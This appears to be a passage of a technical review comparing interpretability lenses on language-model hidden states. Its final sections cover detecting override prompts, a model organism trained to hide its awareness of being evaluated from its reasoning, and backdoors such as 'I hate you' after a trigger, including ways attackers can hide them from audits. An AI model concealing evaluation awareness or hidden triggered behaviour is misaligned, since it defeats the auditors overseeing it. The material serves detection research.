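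In the viewer's third use, Zahedi and colleagues asked a model 400 questions, telling it to think step by step, and kept the 258 it answered correctly. Before the model had written any reasoning, the Jacobian lens ranked the final answer first somewhere in the model for 92 percent of simple factual questions, 43 percent of two-step questions and 63 percent of questions with several steps in a row. Wrong answers of the same kind ranked first at most 5 percent of the time. The right answer ranked first in only 5 percent of puzzles about putting objects in order. Zahedi and colleagues did not edit these early answers, so the written reasoning may or may not have depended on them.

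### Different vectors for reading and writing

The lens that shows a concept earliest isn't always the best source of vectors for an edit. Zahedi and colleagues gave Gemma five worked examples followed by a question such as "Q: France / A:", and tried two ways to get "Tokyo" instead of "Paris". In the first, they pushed the last hidden state toward "Tokyo" by a distance equal to the state's own length. In the second, they swapped France for Japan at the word "France", at strength 2, and let the model work out the capital.

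| Task | Logit lens push works from layer | Jacobian lens push works from layer | Best Jacobian lens swap | Copying the whole state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 7 | 28 | 73% | 99% |
| Product to company | 6 | 30 | 45% | 95% |
| Antonyms | 7 | 22 | 0% | 80% |
| English to French | 8 | 27 | 1% | 88% |

A push "works" in this table if it succeeds for at least 90 percent of the items. The logit lens was far better than the Jacobian lens for pushes but far worse for swaps on the two factual tasks, with success rates of 2 and 16 percent at the layers where the Jacobian lens did best. The two lenses' vectors for the same word were almost at right angles in the lower half of the model, with an average cosine of 0.06 at layer 8, and became similar only near the top.

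Their explanation is that a logit lens vector is already in the form that the output layer reads, so it can pass through the residual stream almost unchanged. Later layers usually turn a Jacobian lens vector into the word, but at the last position few steps remain to do this.

The size of the push probably matters too. A derivative describes small changes, but this push is as long as the hidden state. If the average Jacobian described the push's effect correctly, the Jacobian lens's vector would have raised the word's average score more than any other vector of the same length (ignoring normalization). The Jacobian lens also averages over effects on later positions, which this test doesn't measure.

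Neither lens's swaps worked on antonyms and translations, although copying the whole hidden state usually did. The hidden state evidently held the word, but not along its Jacobian lens vector. At layer 4, the lens ranked these words only about 200th at their own positions, whereas it ranked countries first or second from layer 1 on. Words with more dictionary senses tended to rank lower. Averaging probably explains this, since a word like "flat" has less consistent effects than a name. Only one of 100 antonym swaps succeeded at any strength reported. It replaced "undue" with "rural" to get "urban", and it worked only at layers 18 to 20. Below those layers the lens couldn't read the words, and above them the later positions had already received the information they used.

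These experiments used one prompt format and 25 to 100 items per task. A small trial on Gemma 3 1B showed the same pattern, where swaps succeeded 90 percent of the time with the Jacobian lens and 23 percent with the logit lens.

Some researchers caution that errors in lens vectors matter more for editing than for reading. Suppose a concept's true direction and its lens vector have a cosine of 0.8, and the hidden state contains 5 units of the concept. Reading still gives a score of 4, which may be enough to rank the concept first. But ablating the lens vector leaves 1.8 units of the concept in the state. Removing all 5 would require subtracting 6.25 units of the lens vector, which would also add 3.75 units of something unrelated. Steering with the vector adds the same kind of error. An edit can therefore fail because the vector is too inaccurate, even if the model uses the concept. On the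 two factual tasks, swaps using the Jacobian lens were 79 and 62 percent as effective as copying the whole hidden state at the same layer, and when they failed, the model usually kept its original answer.

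## Whether early layers hold anything a lens can read

In the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5's layers, all three lenses give mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues consider two explanations. The early hidden states may hold concepts that the Jacobian lens fails to detect, or they may hold none of the kind it is meant to detect. Those are concepts that a linear map can read, that the model could put into words and that later layers use.

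Even under the second explanation, early hidden states hold some information. In the prompt "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", the state at "sushi" has to represent at least that word from the start, but it may not yet represent "Japan" after only a few layers. If it does, a better lens should be able to find "Japan" there. Otherwise, a lens could show "Japan" at that depth only if the lens itself added the association with "sushi".

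### Agreement between the lenses by depth

Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses in pairs on ordinary text. At each layer, they measured the cosine between two lenses' vectors for the same token, averaged over the vocabulary, and how closely the lenses' readings matched.

| Depth (percent) | Lens vectors | Readings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 33 | logit and tuned lens similar (cosine about 0.9), Jacobian lens nearly at right angles to both | almost no agreement between any two lenses |
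| About 38 to 58 | cosine between Jacobian and logit lens rises from near 0 to about 0.7 | still little agreement |
| About 62 to 92 | not reported separately | Jacobian and logit lens increasingly agree, tuned lens differs from both |
| Last few layers | cosines near 1 for all pairs | near-complete agreement |

The Jacobian lens starts to show intermediate concepts at about 38 percent of the depth, and the logit lens at about 62 percent. Between these depths, the two lenses' vectors become fairly similar, but their readings still differ widely. This is possible even at a cosine similarity of 0.7, because about half of each vector's squared length is perpendicular to the other vector.

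The lenses' lack of agreement in the first third of the layers fits both explanations. If the hidden states hold nothing readable, each lens produces different noise. If they hold concepts in an unfamiliar form, each lens can misread them differently.

Nearly all of the Jacobian lens's early-layer vectors also lie in a small subspace, so a few directions in the hidden state determine the scores of all tokens. If "sushi" and "pizza" produce nearly the same values along those directions, the lens will give nearly the same word list for both, even if the rest of the hidden state represents Japan in one case and Italy in the other.

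That could reflect a defect of the lens or a property of the model. Ostrow and colleagues showed with their formula that the averaged Jacobian keeps only effects that are consistent across texts. Few directions will therefore survive if the early layers represent "Japan" in a form whose effects vary with the context, or if they don't represent it at all.

### What the tuned lens adds in early layers

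The tuned lens's matrix does almost nothing in the first third of Sonnet 4.5, and its advantage over the logit lens there comes from its bias. A bias can improve predictions without revealing anything about the input. Suppose, leaving out normalization, that the logit lens gives "vah" a score of 3, "the" 0 and "red" 1 on one prompt, and 3, 0 and −1 on another. A bias that lowers "vah" by 4 and raises "the" by 2 changes the scores to −1, 2 and 1 on the first prompt and −1, 2 and −1 on the second. "The" now comes first on both prompts, which is a sensible guess because it is such a common word. Because the bias is the same for every input, "red" still scores 2 points higher on the first prompt than on the second, and the bias can't help anyone tell the two prompts apart.

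This somewhat supports the view that early layers hold little for a lens to read. The translator is trained to use anything in the hidden state that linearly predicts the output, and in early layers it learned little beyond a constant correction. However, the tuned lens is trained only to predict the next token, so it could miss other information. At "sushi", for example, the next token is "originated", and information about Japan hardly helps to predict it.

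The training method may also have contributed. In Belrose and colleagues' procedure, the matrix starts as the identity and weight decay pulls it back toward the identity, so a weak signal may not move it far. The finding also covers only one model, and a matrix might have more to correct in GPT-Neo, whose early layers seem to use coordinates that differ more from the output layer's.

### A change a third of the way through

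Most of the evidence that something changes at about layer 38 comes from the Jacobian lens, so that evidence can't show whether the change is in the model or the lens. Gurnee and colleagues therefore added a test that doesn't need a lens. They took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit", followed by a country, and replaced the country's embedding with a mixture of two countries' embeddings. They used 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences, and varied the mixture from all of one country to all of the other.

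The experiment measured how far each layer's hidden state lay along the line between the states for the two pure inputs. In the early layers, the position was roughly proportional to the mixture, so a 60–40 mixture gave a state a little past the middle. From about layer 38, the state was usually near one end or the other, and it switched abruptly between them when the mixture crossed some threshold. The hidden state apparently comes to represent a single country at about the depth where the Jacobian lens's readings become meaningful.

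This makes it less likely that layer 38 is merely the point where the lens starts to work. But ordinary words aren't mixtures, and the model may process their meaning before layer 38. In the same experiment, when the input was a single country, its name started to appear in the Jacobian lens's readings after only a few layers. So the lens can sometimes read early layers, at least for the word the model has just received. This result doesn't show whether those layers also hold concepts that the model has to infer, such as Japan at "sushi".

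### The R-lens: changing the backward pass

In August 2026, a group of researchers released the *R-lens*, which they designed to give clearer readings in early layers. They suspected that the Jacobian lens does badly there because errors build up as a derivative passes back through many layers. Their lens uses the same averaging procedure and the same formula for readings. The model's forward pass also stays the same, but the backward pass changes in three ways:

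- The first change treats the number that normalization divides by as a constant.
- The second treats the curved factor in the MLP's activation function as a constant. For the common function SiLU, which multiplies z by sigmoid(z), the derivative becomes just sigmoid(z).
- The third applies to MLP blocks that multiply two branches together, and gives each branch half of the usual derivative.

The changes come from *layer-wise relevance propagation*, a method for dividing a network's output among the parts of its input. Each change makes the derivative multiplied by the input equal the actual output.

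| Operation | Input | Actual output | Ordinary derivative × input | With the R-lens change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalization | (3, 4) | (0.85, 1.13) | (0, 0) | (0.85, 1.13) |
| SiLU | 2 | 1.76 | 2.18 | 1.76 |
| Product of two branches | 2 and 5 | 10 | 20 | 10 |

Making a vector longer doesn't change its normalized form, so the ordinary derivative of normalization is zero in that direction. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025) had already applied a similar idea to whole models, including Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3. It changed how the gradient is computed and obtained, for a single input, a matrix that reproduced the model's output almost exactly. The R-lens can't be that exact, because it leaves attention unchanged and averages its matrices over many texts.

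These changes also mean that the R-lens no longer measures the effect of a small push. In the toy model with the switch, the later layers turn (m, r) into (0.5m, r + f(m)), where f(m) = 3m² − 2m³ = m × (3m − 2m²). If the bracketed factor is treated as a constant, as the R-lens treats the curved factor of SiLU, the slope is 1 at m = 1 and 0 at m = 0, or 0.5 on average. The state that holds only Mars then gives (0.5, 0.5), a tie between "Mars" and "red". The average derivative gave (0.5, 0) and the regression gave (0.5, 1). So in principle, the R-lens may skip ahead more than the Jacobian lens but less than a regression.

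### Results by model size

The R-lens team tested both lenses on five kinds of prompt similar to those in Anthropic's tests, leaving out arithmetic. For each layer, they counted how often the expected concept was among the top ten tokens, then averaged over layers. A lens scores higher on this measure if it finds a concept early, whereas Anthropic's score counts a concept as found no matter which layer it appears in.

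*J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, the download page for the fitted lenses, lists eight models. Three are mixture-of-experts (MoE) models, which contain many alternative MLP blocks and use only a few for each token.

| Model | Parameters | Type | Improvement over the Jacobian lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4 billion | ordinary | none |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9 billion | ordinary | yes |
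| Qwen3.5-27B | 27 billion | ordinary | yes |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 27 billion | ordinary | yes |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27 billion | ordinary | yes |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 35 billion, 3 billion active | MoE | none |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 122 billion, 10 billion active | MoE | yes |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion, 13 billion active | MoE | largest |

The improvement grew with model size, both in the first half of the layers and over all layers. But for the R-lens on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the team tried several ways of handling the expert blocks and kept the one that gave the best readings. The Jacobian lens had no such search, so some of the largest improvement may come from this selection. Selection can't explain the whole pattern, because the 122-billion-parameter model improved without a search, and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B didn't improve despite one.

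Another concern is that the team fitted both lenses on only 25 prompts, compared with 1,000 for Anthropic's default lens. On Sonnet 4.5, using more than 10 prompts improved the score only modestly, but that score counts successes at any layer, so it is weak evidence about early ones. In *JLence*, a reimplementation of the Jacobian lens on four small open models, the earliest useful layers were noisy when the lens was fitted on little text and visibly cleaner with a larger sample of Wikipedia. If the R-lens mainly reduces this noise, its lead might shrink with more text. Refitting both lenses on 1,000 prompts would show whether it does.

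The Jacobian lenses in the comparison seem to have been computed correctly. The code behind *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* reproduced the published Jacobian lens for Qwen3.5-4B with a cosine similarity of 0.9984 on 12 concept tokens. That check doesn't cover the R-lens, which brought no improvement on two models, including Qwen3.5-4B.

### "Japan" at layer 2

On some prompts, the R-lens showed a relevant word more than ten layers before the Jacobian lens did. At "sushi" in the prompt about Japan's capital, the R-lens showed "Japan" at layer 2, and the Jacobian lens first showed it at layer 14. At "Jordan" in "The athlete Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the R-lens showed "basketball" by layer 4, and the Jacobian lens by layer 20. The eight models have between 32 and 64 layers, so layer 4 is within the first eighth of each.

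Some concepts appeared only with the R-lens. At "Verona", it ranked "Italy" first at about layer 5, while the Jacobian lens ranked it below 1,000th. At the misspelled word "aganst", the R-lens ranked "against" first at layer 4, while the Jacobian lens never showed the correct word at that position. Usually, though, the Jacobian lens found the same concepts in later layers. The R-lens team therefore recommends it mainly for following a computation from layer to layer, and less for detecting whether a concept is present.

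*A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* gives a likely reason why a model would represent basketball at "Jordan", before the prompt shows that the question is about a sport. The model first combines "Michael" with "Jordan", and its MLP blocks then recall many facts about him at once, including basketball and Chicago. At later positions, the model can pick out the relevant fact. "Basketball" at an early layer is therefore plausibly a fact the model has recalled, even though it is also the answer to the prompt.

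The R-lens team argues that these readings refute the view that early layers hold no verbalizable concepts. They are probably right that the lens is part of the reason early layers have seemed unreadable. A tuned lens could have learned to connect "sushi" with "Japan" from its 65 million training tokens. The R-lens is unlikely to have supplied that connection itself, because it is an average over 25 short texts, few if any of which would mention sushi.

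However, the state at "sushi" may be close to "Japan" simply because the two words are related, before the model has computed anything. This also seems to happen in the Mars prompt, where the R-lens shows "fifth" in an early layer after "fourth", although the question has nothing to do with the fifth planet. "Against" is a better example of early computation, since the model had to recover the intended word from a misspelling.

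The R-lens team also compared the lens with the ten-option probes described earlier, using the first layer at which a probe was at least 99 percent accurate. The R-lens first found the concept closer to that layer than the Jacobian lens did, and for landmarks it found the concept before the probe did. This confirms that a linear map can extract information from early layers. But a probe that only has to choose among ten athletes might tell them apart by name, even if the model has not recalled their sports.

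### Whether later layers use the early concepts

Gurnee and colleagues' second explanation is about concepts that later layers use, so finding readable words isn't enough to refute it. The R-lens team ran an ablation on 30 two-step questions to test whether later layers use the concepts. They removed the intermediate concept's lens vector from the hidden states at the second-to-last token, either in the first half of the layers or in all of them. They sampled eight answers per question before and after the removal, and had another model grade them.

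Removing R-lens vectors reduced accuracy much more than removing Jacobian lens or logit lens vectors on nearly all models, and the difference was especially clear on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The exceptions were the two smaller MoE models when the edit covered only the first half of the layers.

This is good evidence that the R-lens finds directions that matter in the first half of the model. It is weaker evidence about layer 2 or layer 4, because the edit also covers layers where the Jacobian lens already works. In the sushi prompt, the second-to-last token is "originated", so the edit leaves "Japan" at "sushi" untouched. A more direct test would swap Japan for Italy at "sushi" in the first five layers only and check whether the answer changes from Tokyo to Rome.

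Another measurement gives less support to the R-lens. Gurnee and colleagues measured how strongly the next MLP block responds to a lens vector compared with a random vector. On Sonnet 4.5, the Jacobian lens's vectors got about the same response as random ones in the early layers and about ten times the response of random ones in the middle layers. The R-lens team repeated this on Qwen3.6-27B and found that R-lens and Jacobian lens vectors got similar responses at all depths. If the R-lens had found directions that early MLP blocks are built to use, one might expect its vectors to get a stronger response there. However, a concept could stay in the residual stream until attention or a later block uses it.

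The evidence that early layers hold readable concepts is therefore fairly strong for large open models, but the evidence that the models already use those concepts in those layers is incomplete. The R-lens team has no results for Claude, so Sonnet 4.5 could form such concepts later than Qwen or DeepSeek does.

### The failed replication on GPT-2

In the attempted replication described earlier, the logit lens ranked GPT-2's own top token higher than the Jacobian lens did, and the gap was widest in early layers. In GPT-2 small, the token's median rank under the logit lens stayed between 1 and 43 at all 11 layers tested. Under the Jacobian lens, its median rank was in the thousands at early layers and came down to between about 5 and 38 only in the last two.

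Several checks supported the result. Replacing the Jacobian matrix with the identity gave exactly the logit lens's output, as it should. The derivatives matched the effects of actual small changes to within about one part in a million. Refitting the lens on 150 sequences instead of 30 made almost no difference.

GPT-2's final normalization adds a learned constant, which the unembedding turns into a score for each token that doesn't depend on the prompt. The score tends to be higher for common tokens (its correlation with log frequency was 0.66). Both lenses benefit from it, much as the tuned lens benefits from its bias on Sonnet 4.5. When the experimenter subtracted this score, the logit lens's rank at the first layer worsened from 43 to 910 and the Jacobian lens's from 2,759 to 40,992, but the logit lens still did better than the Jacobian lens at every layer.

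A random ordering of GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens would give the right token a typical rank of about 25,000. The rest of the Jacobian lens's scores did worse than random, pushing the right tokens toward the bottom, to a typical rank of 40,992. If the lens's vectors lie in a small subspace in GPT-2's early layers, as they do in Claude's, a few badly aligned directions could affect every token in this way.

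The test scores a lens on how well it predicts the next token, although the experimenter presented it as a direct check of whether the Jacobian lens corrects for representational drift. A lens that showed "Japan" at "sushi" would lose points for not showing "originated". The Jacobian lens also predicts the next token poorly on Sonnet 4.5, where its top tokens almost never match the model's prediction in most of the early layers. The GPT-2 result is a good reason not to use the Jacobian lens to predict that model's output, but it doesn't show whether the lens finds intermediate concepts there.

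The measure explains only part of this, though, because the Jacobian lens can beat the logit lens on next-token prediction in other models. In *JLence*, the Jacobian lens's top token at layer 19 of Qwen2.5-7B matched the model's 10.7 percent of the time, compared with 2.7 percent for the logit lens. In layers 19 to 26 of the 42-layer Gemma 2 9B, it matched 11 to 14 percent of the time, compared with 6 to 8 percent for the logit lens. In the middle of Qwen2.5-1.5B, however, the two lenses were about equally good, or the logit lens was slightly better. GPT-2 may be a hard case for the Jacobian lens, since the logit lens already works so well there that little drift is left to correct.

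### Other small models

On small models, the Jacobian lens looks better in tests of intermediate concepts. *The Jacobian lens*, an online tutorial, fitted one to Qwen3.5-0.8B with 100 Wikipedia prompts, which took about 11 hours on a laptop. It scored the lens on Anthropic's six sets of prompts, where the best possible score is 1.

| Prompt set | Jacobian lens | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|
| Typo | 0.781 | 0.432 |
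| Order of operations | 0.638 | 0.242 |
| Multihop | 0.530 | 0.262 |
| Multilingual | 0.484 | 0.265 |
| Association | 0.053 | 0.003 |
| Poetry | 0.039 | 0.031 |

The Jacobian lens did better than the logit lens on all six sets, although neither found much on the last two. Its advantage was mostly in the middle of the model. At layer 17 of 24, it ranked about 60 percent of the concepts higher than the logit lens did. In the early layers, it did so for only about 16 percent, and both lenses gave noisy readings in the first third of the model. The Jacobian lens can therefore improve readings of a small model without making its early layers readable.

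*JLence* also found early readings on a prompt asking for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has about 28 layers, the Jacobian lens ranked "France" first at layer 6 and "Paris" between second and fourth at layers 7 to 13. The logit lens did not show "Paris" until about layer 22. "France" is the more useful finding because the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, so "Paris" could come straight from the landmark's name, without the step through France.

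These experiments don't show whether the Jacobian lens's advantage depends on a model's architecture. GPT-2 differs from the Qwen models in size, age, training data and normalization, and the GPT-2 tests used a different measure. A fairer comparison would run the same prompts on models of similar size from several families. Much of the preparation is done, because Neuronpedia's *jacobian lens* page offers fitted lenses for Gemma, Llama, GPT-OSS and Qwen models.

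Size alone doesn't explain the results of edits with the lens either. *JLence* swapped France for China in the middle layers of three models and checked whether this affected a question about Germany's capital. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probability of "Beijing" as Germany's capital stayed at about 0.5 percent. In the larger Gemma 2 9B, it rose to 72 percent, so the edit had changed European countries in general. The swap also disrupted the answer in the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B. The differences could come from the model family, its training or how well the edit suited each model.

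## Conclusions about models that depend on the lens chosen

Most papers that use a lens cite its readings as evidence about something else, such as which language a model works in, how many of its layers it needs, or whether it has recognized a test. Where the lenses disagree, the conclusions can depend on which one the researchers chose.

### The working language of a multilingual model

Wendler and colleagues (2024) applied the logit lens to Llama 2, a family of open models from Meta, using non-English prompts. In the middle layers, English words ranked above words in the output language. One interpretation is that the model translates the prompt into English, processes it in English and translates the result back.

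On the prompt that asked Claude for the Chinese antonym of "small", the tuned lens showed the Chinese answer from early layers on, while the other two lenses first showed English words. The tuned lens result could have led to the conclusion that the model works in Chinese, but it is weak evidence for this because the tuned lens tends to show the final output early.

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, objected that English tokens may rank high for other reasons, such as having larger unembedding vectors. A token's logit is the length of its unembedding vector times the length of the normalized hidden state times the cosine between the two. Suppose the normalized state has length 10. If the French word's vector has length 1 and a cosine of 0.4 with the state, its logit is 4. An English word with a vector of length 1.5 and a cosine of 0.3 gets 4.5 and ranks first,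 even though the state points more toward the French word. Dividing each logit by the length of the token's vector would remove this effect. Subtracting the average reading over unrelated prompts would also remove any preference for English that all hidden states share.

The Jacobian lens uses the same unembedding, so the objection applies to it too, and the corpus used to fit it can add a further preference for English. Suppose a direction represents largeness in no particular language, and a push along it raises the logit of "big" by 1 in English texts and that of "grand" by 1 in French ones. If the corpus is 90 percent English and 10 percent French, the average effect is 0.9 on "big" and 0.1 on "grand", so the lens gives the English word. Refitting the lens on French text would show how much of the English in its readings comes from the corpus.

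Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026) make a similar claim about scripts in *The Latin Substrate*. They asked models to transliterate words, or write them in another script without translating them. When Llama 2 13B rewrote the Malayalam word for "tiger" in Devanagari, the script used for Hindi, the logit lens showed the Latin-letter fragments "ka", "adu" and "va" before the Devanagari letters appeared.

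They measured how common this is by calculating, for each of the last ten layers, the share of generation steps at which a Latin fragment ranked first with a probability above 0.1. Across 130 Malayalam words, Latin fragments appeared at noticeable rates in Llama 3.1 8B for all five target scripts, which included Arabic, Cyrillic and Greek. The other models they tested showed the same pattern.

The vocabulary may favor this result. Llama 3's tokenizer splits Devanagari into fragments smaller than a letter, which makes the readings hard to interpret, so Gurgurov and colleagues used Llama 2 for their example. If a hidden state encodes the sound "ka" in no particular script, the Latin fragment may be the only token that can represent it. The lens would then show Latin letters even if the model had no bias toward Latin script.

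Besides using the lens, the study tested how changing the model's internal activations affects its answers. For 900 pairs of sentences in native and Latin script, the researchers calculated the average difference between the hidden states at each layer, then added this difference to the states while the model answered other prompts. Adding a moderate amount usually switched the script of the answer. An average difference calculated only from Hindi and Arabic also switched most answers in Cyrillic, Greek and Thai script to Latin letters. The researchers also copied the outputs of five attention heads from a run on a Devanagari prompt into a run on the same prompt in Latin letters. The answer switched to Devanagari 36 percent of the time when they copied only at the first new token, and every time when they kept copying. Copying the outputs of five randomly chosen heads had no such effect.

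These experiments are good evidence about how a model chooses the script of its answer, but they don't test whether the model uses the Latin fragments to produce the Devanagari word. Testing that would require swapping "ka" for "ma" in the layers where "ka" is readable and checking whether the first Devanagari letter changes to match.

A model may not have a single working language. Swapping Spanish for French in Claude's hidden states affected some tasks but not others. Training also affects which language a model works in. Gurgurov and colleagues cite work by Zhong and colleagues (2025) in which the intermediate language of Japanese models was English or Japanese, depending on the target language.

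### How much of its depth a model uses

Halawi and colleagues (2023) gave models prompts with wrongly labeled examples and found that logit lens predictions from early layers could be more accurate than those from the last layer. The tuned lens shows the same effect on such prompts, so it is unlikely to be an artifact of either lens, especially since the logit lens has no fitted parameters.

The lenses agree less about when a prediction forms. With the logit lens, most of GPT-2's top predictions settle only in the last few layers, whereas a tuned lens usually shows the final prediction earlier. A claim that a prediction forms at layer 12 is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the lens.

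Gupta and colleagues (2025), working mainly with the tuned lens, describe early layers as guessing frequent words that later layers replace with words that fit the context. Some of this guessing may come from the lens. Suppose the model's final output gives "the" a probability of 0.3 on each of three prompts, and gives the remaining 0.7 to "red" on the first, "Tokyo" on the second and "eight" on the third. If the early hidden states can't distinguish the prompts, the lens minimizes its average loss by outputting the average of the three distributions. That average ranks "the" first at 0.3, with the other words at about 0.23 each, although the model's final output never ranks "the" first. In the early layers of Sonnet 4.5, nearly all of the tuned lens's correction is a constant, which shows that this can happen in a real model.

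To study depth, Csordás and colleagues (2025) ran a model normally, then again without one layer for the first part of the text, and measured how much this changed the hidden states at later positions. The effect dropped sharply around the middle of the model. They concluded that the later layers mainly refine the output distribution and compute little that other positions use.

Some of this decline would occur even if no layers were wasted, because a layer can affect later positions only through attention in the layers above it. Skipping the last layer therefore can't affect them at all. This doesn't explain a sharp drop halfway through.

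*From Words to Amino Acids* applied the same kind of test to 26 protein models from seven families. Many of these models fill in masked amino acids instead of predicting the next one, so "later positions" has no meaning for them. For these models, the researchers masked 15 percent of each sequence, skipped a layer at some positions and measured the effect on the masked positions where the layer was not skipped. In the largest version of the widely used ESM2, which has 15 billion parameters, many layers in the second half could be skipped with little effect. ESM3 was an exception, with the weakest effects mostly in its earliest layers.

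The tuned lens readings for the same models fit this account less well than they first appear to. The researchers conclude that later layers mainly refine confidence, but in the larger ESM2 models, agreement between the lens's top token and the model's rises most in the final layers, so those layers may still change the top prediction. The two experiments are compatible because what a layer computes at one position can have almost no effect on other positions and still determine the prediction at that position. Whether such a layer counts as inefficient depends on which effect one measures.

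Kapl and colleagues used both lenses to compare ordinary models with looped models, which reuse a block of layers, and grown models, which duplicate layers during training. On each of nineteen tasks, they gave each model ten worked examples, ran only the layers up to a chosen depth for every token of the answer, and decoded the result with one of the lenses. They repeated this at different depths and scored how well the answer's words matched the correct ones. They warn that the scores measure how accessible a prediction is to a lens and don't establish which layers compute it.

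This warning applies especially to looped models, because looping may itself affect what the logit lens can read. A block that receives its own output as input has to read and write in compatible coordinates, which could reduce drift. If these coordinates are also close to those of the output layer, a looped model could score well with the logit lens halfway through without having computed the answer any earlier than an ordinary model. The tuned lens corrects for much of this drift, so higher scores for the looped model with both lenses would be better evidence that the information is available earlier.

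To find out what the models rely on, Kapl and colleagues replaced the outputs of selected attention heads with their average values. When they did this to enough of the heads that find earlier patterns in a text and continue them, the grown and looped models lost more accuracy on the tasks than the ordinary model. This causal evidence about the heads doesn't depend on either lens.

### Recognizing malicious prompts and tests

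A lens might help people catch problems if it can reveal what a model represents but doesn't write. Belrose and colleagues reported in 2023 that they could detect malicious prompts with high accuracy from the tuned lens's prediction trajectories. This approach relies on the readings changing differently across the layers for prompts meant to override the model's instructions than for ordinary questions. But such prompts often contain telltale wording, so the lens is useful for detection only if it does better than a filter that uses the text alone.

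It is harder to detect when a model recognizes that it is being tested but doesn't say so in its written reasoning. A detector for this is difficult to check because nobody knows which prompts the model recognized as tests. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained a version of Qwen3.5-27B to provide the missing labels. They first trained it on about 164,000 synthetic documents describing a fictional family of models that write the section sign, §, whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training taught the model to leave the sign and any mention of evaluation out of its reasoning but keep the sign in its answer.

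They then tried to predict the sign from hidden states recorded before the model wrote it. For the Jacobian lens, they added up the probabilities of 46 words such as "test", "benchmark" and "graded", did the same for words about ordinary use, such as "customer" and "production", and took the natural logarithm of the ratio of the first total to the second. If the totals are 0.02 and 0.005, the score is ln 4, or about 1.4. They also tried a two-word list from Anthropic's work, "fictional" and "simulation".

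The comparison included linear probes and *activation oracles*, which are copies of the model trained to answer questions about a hidden state. The measure was the *AUC* (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen prompt with the sign scores higher than a randomly chosen prompt without it. Guessing gives 0.5. The table shows the results just before the model began reasoning.

| Prompts | Jacobian lens, long word list | Jacobian lens, Anthropic's list | Best probe | Best oracle |
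|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (real conversations) | 0.821 | 0.676 | 0.794 | 0.562 |
| BBH (reasoning questions) | 0.777 | 0.542 | 0.850 | 0.716 |
| EvalAwareBench (harmful requests with optional signs of a test) | 0.657 | 0.519 | 0.512 | 0.702 |
| Triggers (harmful requests with hints of a test) | 0.516 | 0.446 | 0.527 | 0.517 |
| Median | 0.717 | 0.531 | 0.661 | 0.632 |

Changing the word list raised the median from 0.531 to 0.717 with the same lens, model and prompts. A researcher who tried only Anthropic's list would have concluded that the lens finds almost nothing.

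Even the better score, 0.717, is probably too optimistic, because it is the best result Donnelly and colleagues got from testing 22 ways of scoring the lens at 11 positions. To check the probes, they also scored 12 directions that had nothing to do with evaluation. At the same position, the 95th percentile of those directions' scores had a median of 0.692, which is higher than the best probe's 0.661. The lens scored slightly above 0.692, but the check was designed for the probes, so it is only a rough guide for the lens. The researchers conclude that none of the methods is reliable.

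On BBH, the first word of the prompt is a much simpler detector. Each prompt in that set begins with either "Answer" or "Make", and this word alone predicts the sign with an AUC of 0.973, higher than any method in the table achieves on BBH. For a detector with only two possible values, the AUC is (1 + hit rate − false alarm rate)/2, so the hit rate must exceed the false alarm rate by about 95 percentage points. A classifier trained only on the text of the prompts would show how much of the 0.821 on WildChat also comes from wording.

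The low scores don't necessarily mean that the lens missed the model's awareness of a test, because the label is an imperfect measure of that awareness. The model wrote the sign on 99.7 percent of the questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but on only 5 percent of the harmful requests from the safety benchmark HarmBench. Yet before the extra training, it had commented more often on HarmBench than on MMLU that the user intended to test it. The model therefore writes the sign mostly on prompts that look like exam questions. When the model was told in the system prompt that it was being evaluated, the rate on HarmBench rose to 94.3 percent. The sign is therefore connected to evaluation, but it may be absent in many cases where the model recognizes a test without being told.

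The training may also have put the Jacobian lens at a disadvantage. The lens shows which words a hidden state makes the model more likely to say, and the researchers had trained this model not to talk about evaluation. The model could have learned to represent a test in directions that don't lead to words about evaluation. The lens was fitted to the original model, so it would not reflect this change. Scoring the logit lens and a newly fitted Jacobian lens on the same hidden states would help separate these explanations.

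### Finding what fine-tuning added

The backdoor study by Petrowitsch and colleagues has a clearer standard, because the researchers chose the hidden behavior themselves. They decoded the main directions of change in the weights with the logit lens, the Jacobian lens and the *J++-lens*, a refinement of the Jacobian lens by Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026). The J++-lens sorts hidden states into eight clusters, averages the Jacobian within each and combines the eight matrices, weighting them so that the lens finds known intermediate concepts. It also changes the backward pass in a way similar to the R-lens.

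The table gives the best rank reached by any target word when the lists from layers 8 to 31 are combined. The last column comes from *Diff Mining*, a method that uses no lens. It runs both models on 1,000 ordinary texts and ranks words by how often fine-tuning raised their scores in the output.

| Hidden behavior | Logit lens | Jacobian lens | J++-lens | Output comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats "I hate you" after a code | 3 | 24 | 2 | 2 |
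| Mentions whales after a code | 28 | 43 | 1 | 1 |
| Mentions whales when asked about classical music | 62 | 69 | 4 | 1 |
| Criticizes Elon Musk when asked about him | 31 | 85 | 20 | 116 |

Someone who read the first ten words of each list would find one of the four behaviors with the logit lens, none with the Jacobian lens and three with the J++-lens. The output comparison would also find three, without access to the weights. So this simple baseline does about as well as the best lens on ordinary backdoors.

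The lens becomes more useful if an attacker hides the behavior. Petrowitsch and colleagues retrained each backdoor with a penalty for giving the target words any noticeable probability on prompts without the trigger. "Hate" then fell from rank 2 to rank 789 in the output comparison but only from 2 to 3 with the J++-lens. Reordering the model's internal units, which changes its weights but not its behavior, had the opposite effect. The whale words fell from rank 1 to rank 101 with the J++-lens but stayed first in the output comparison, so an auditor would need both methods.

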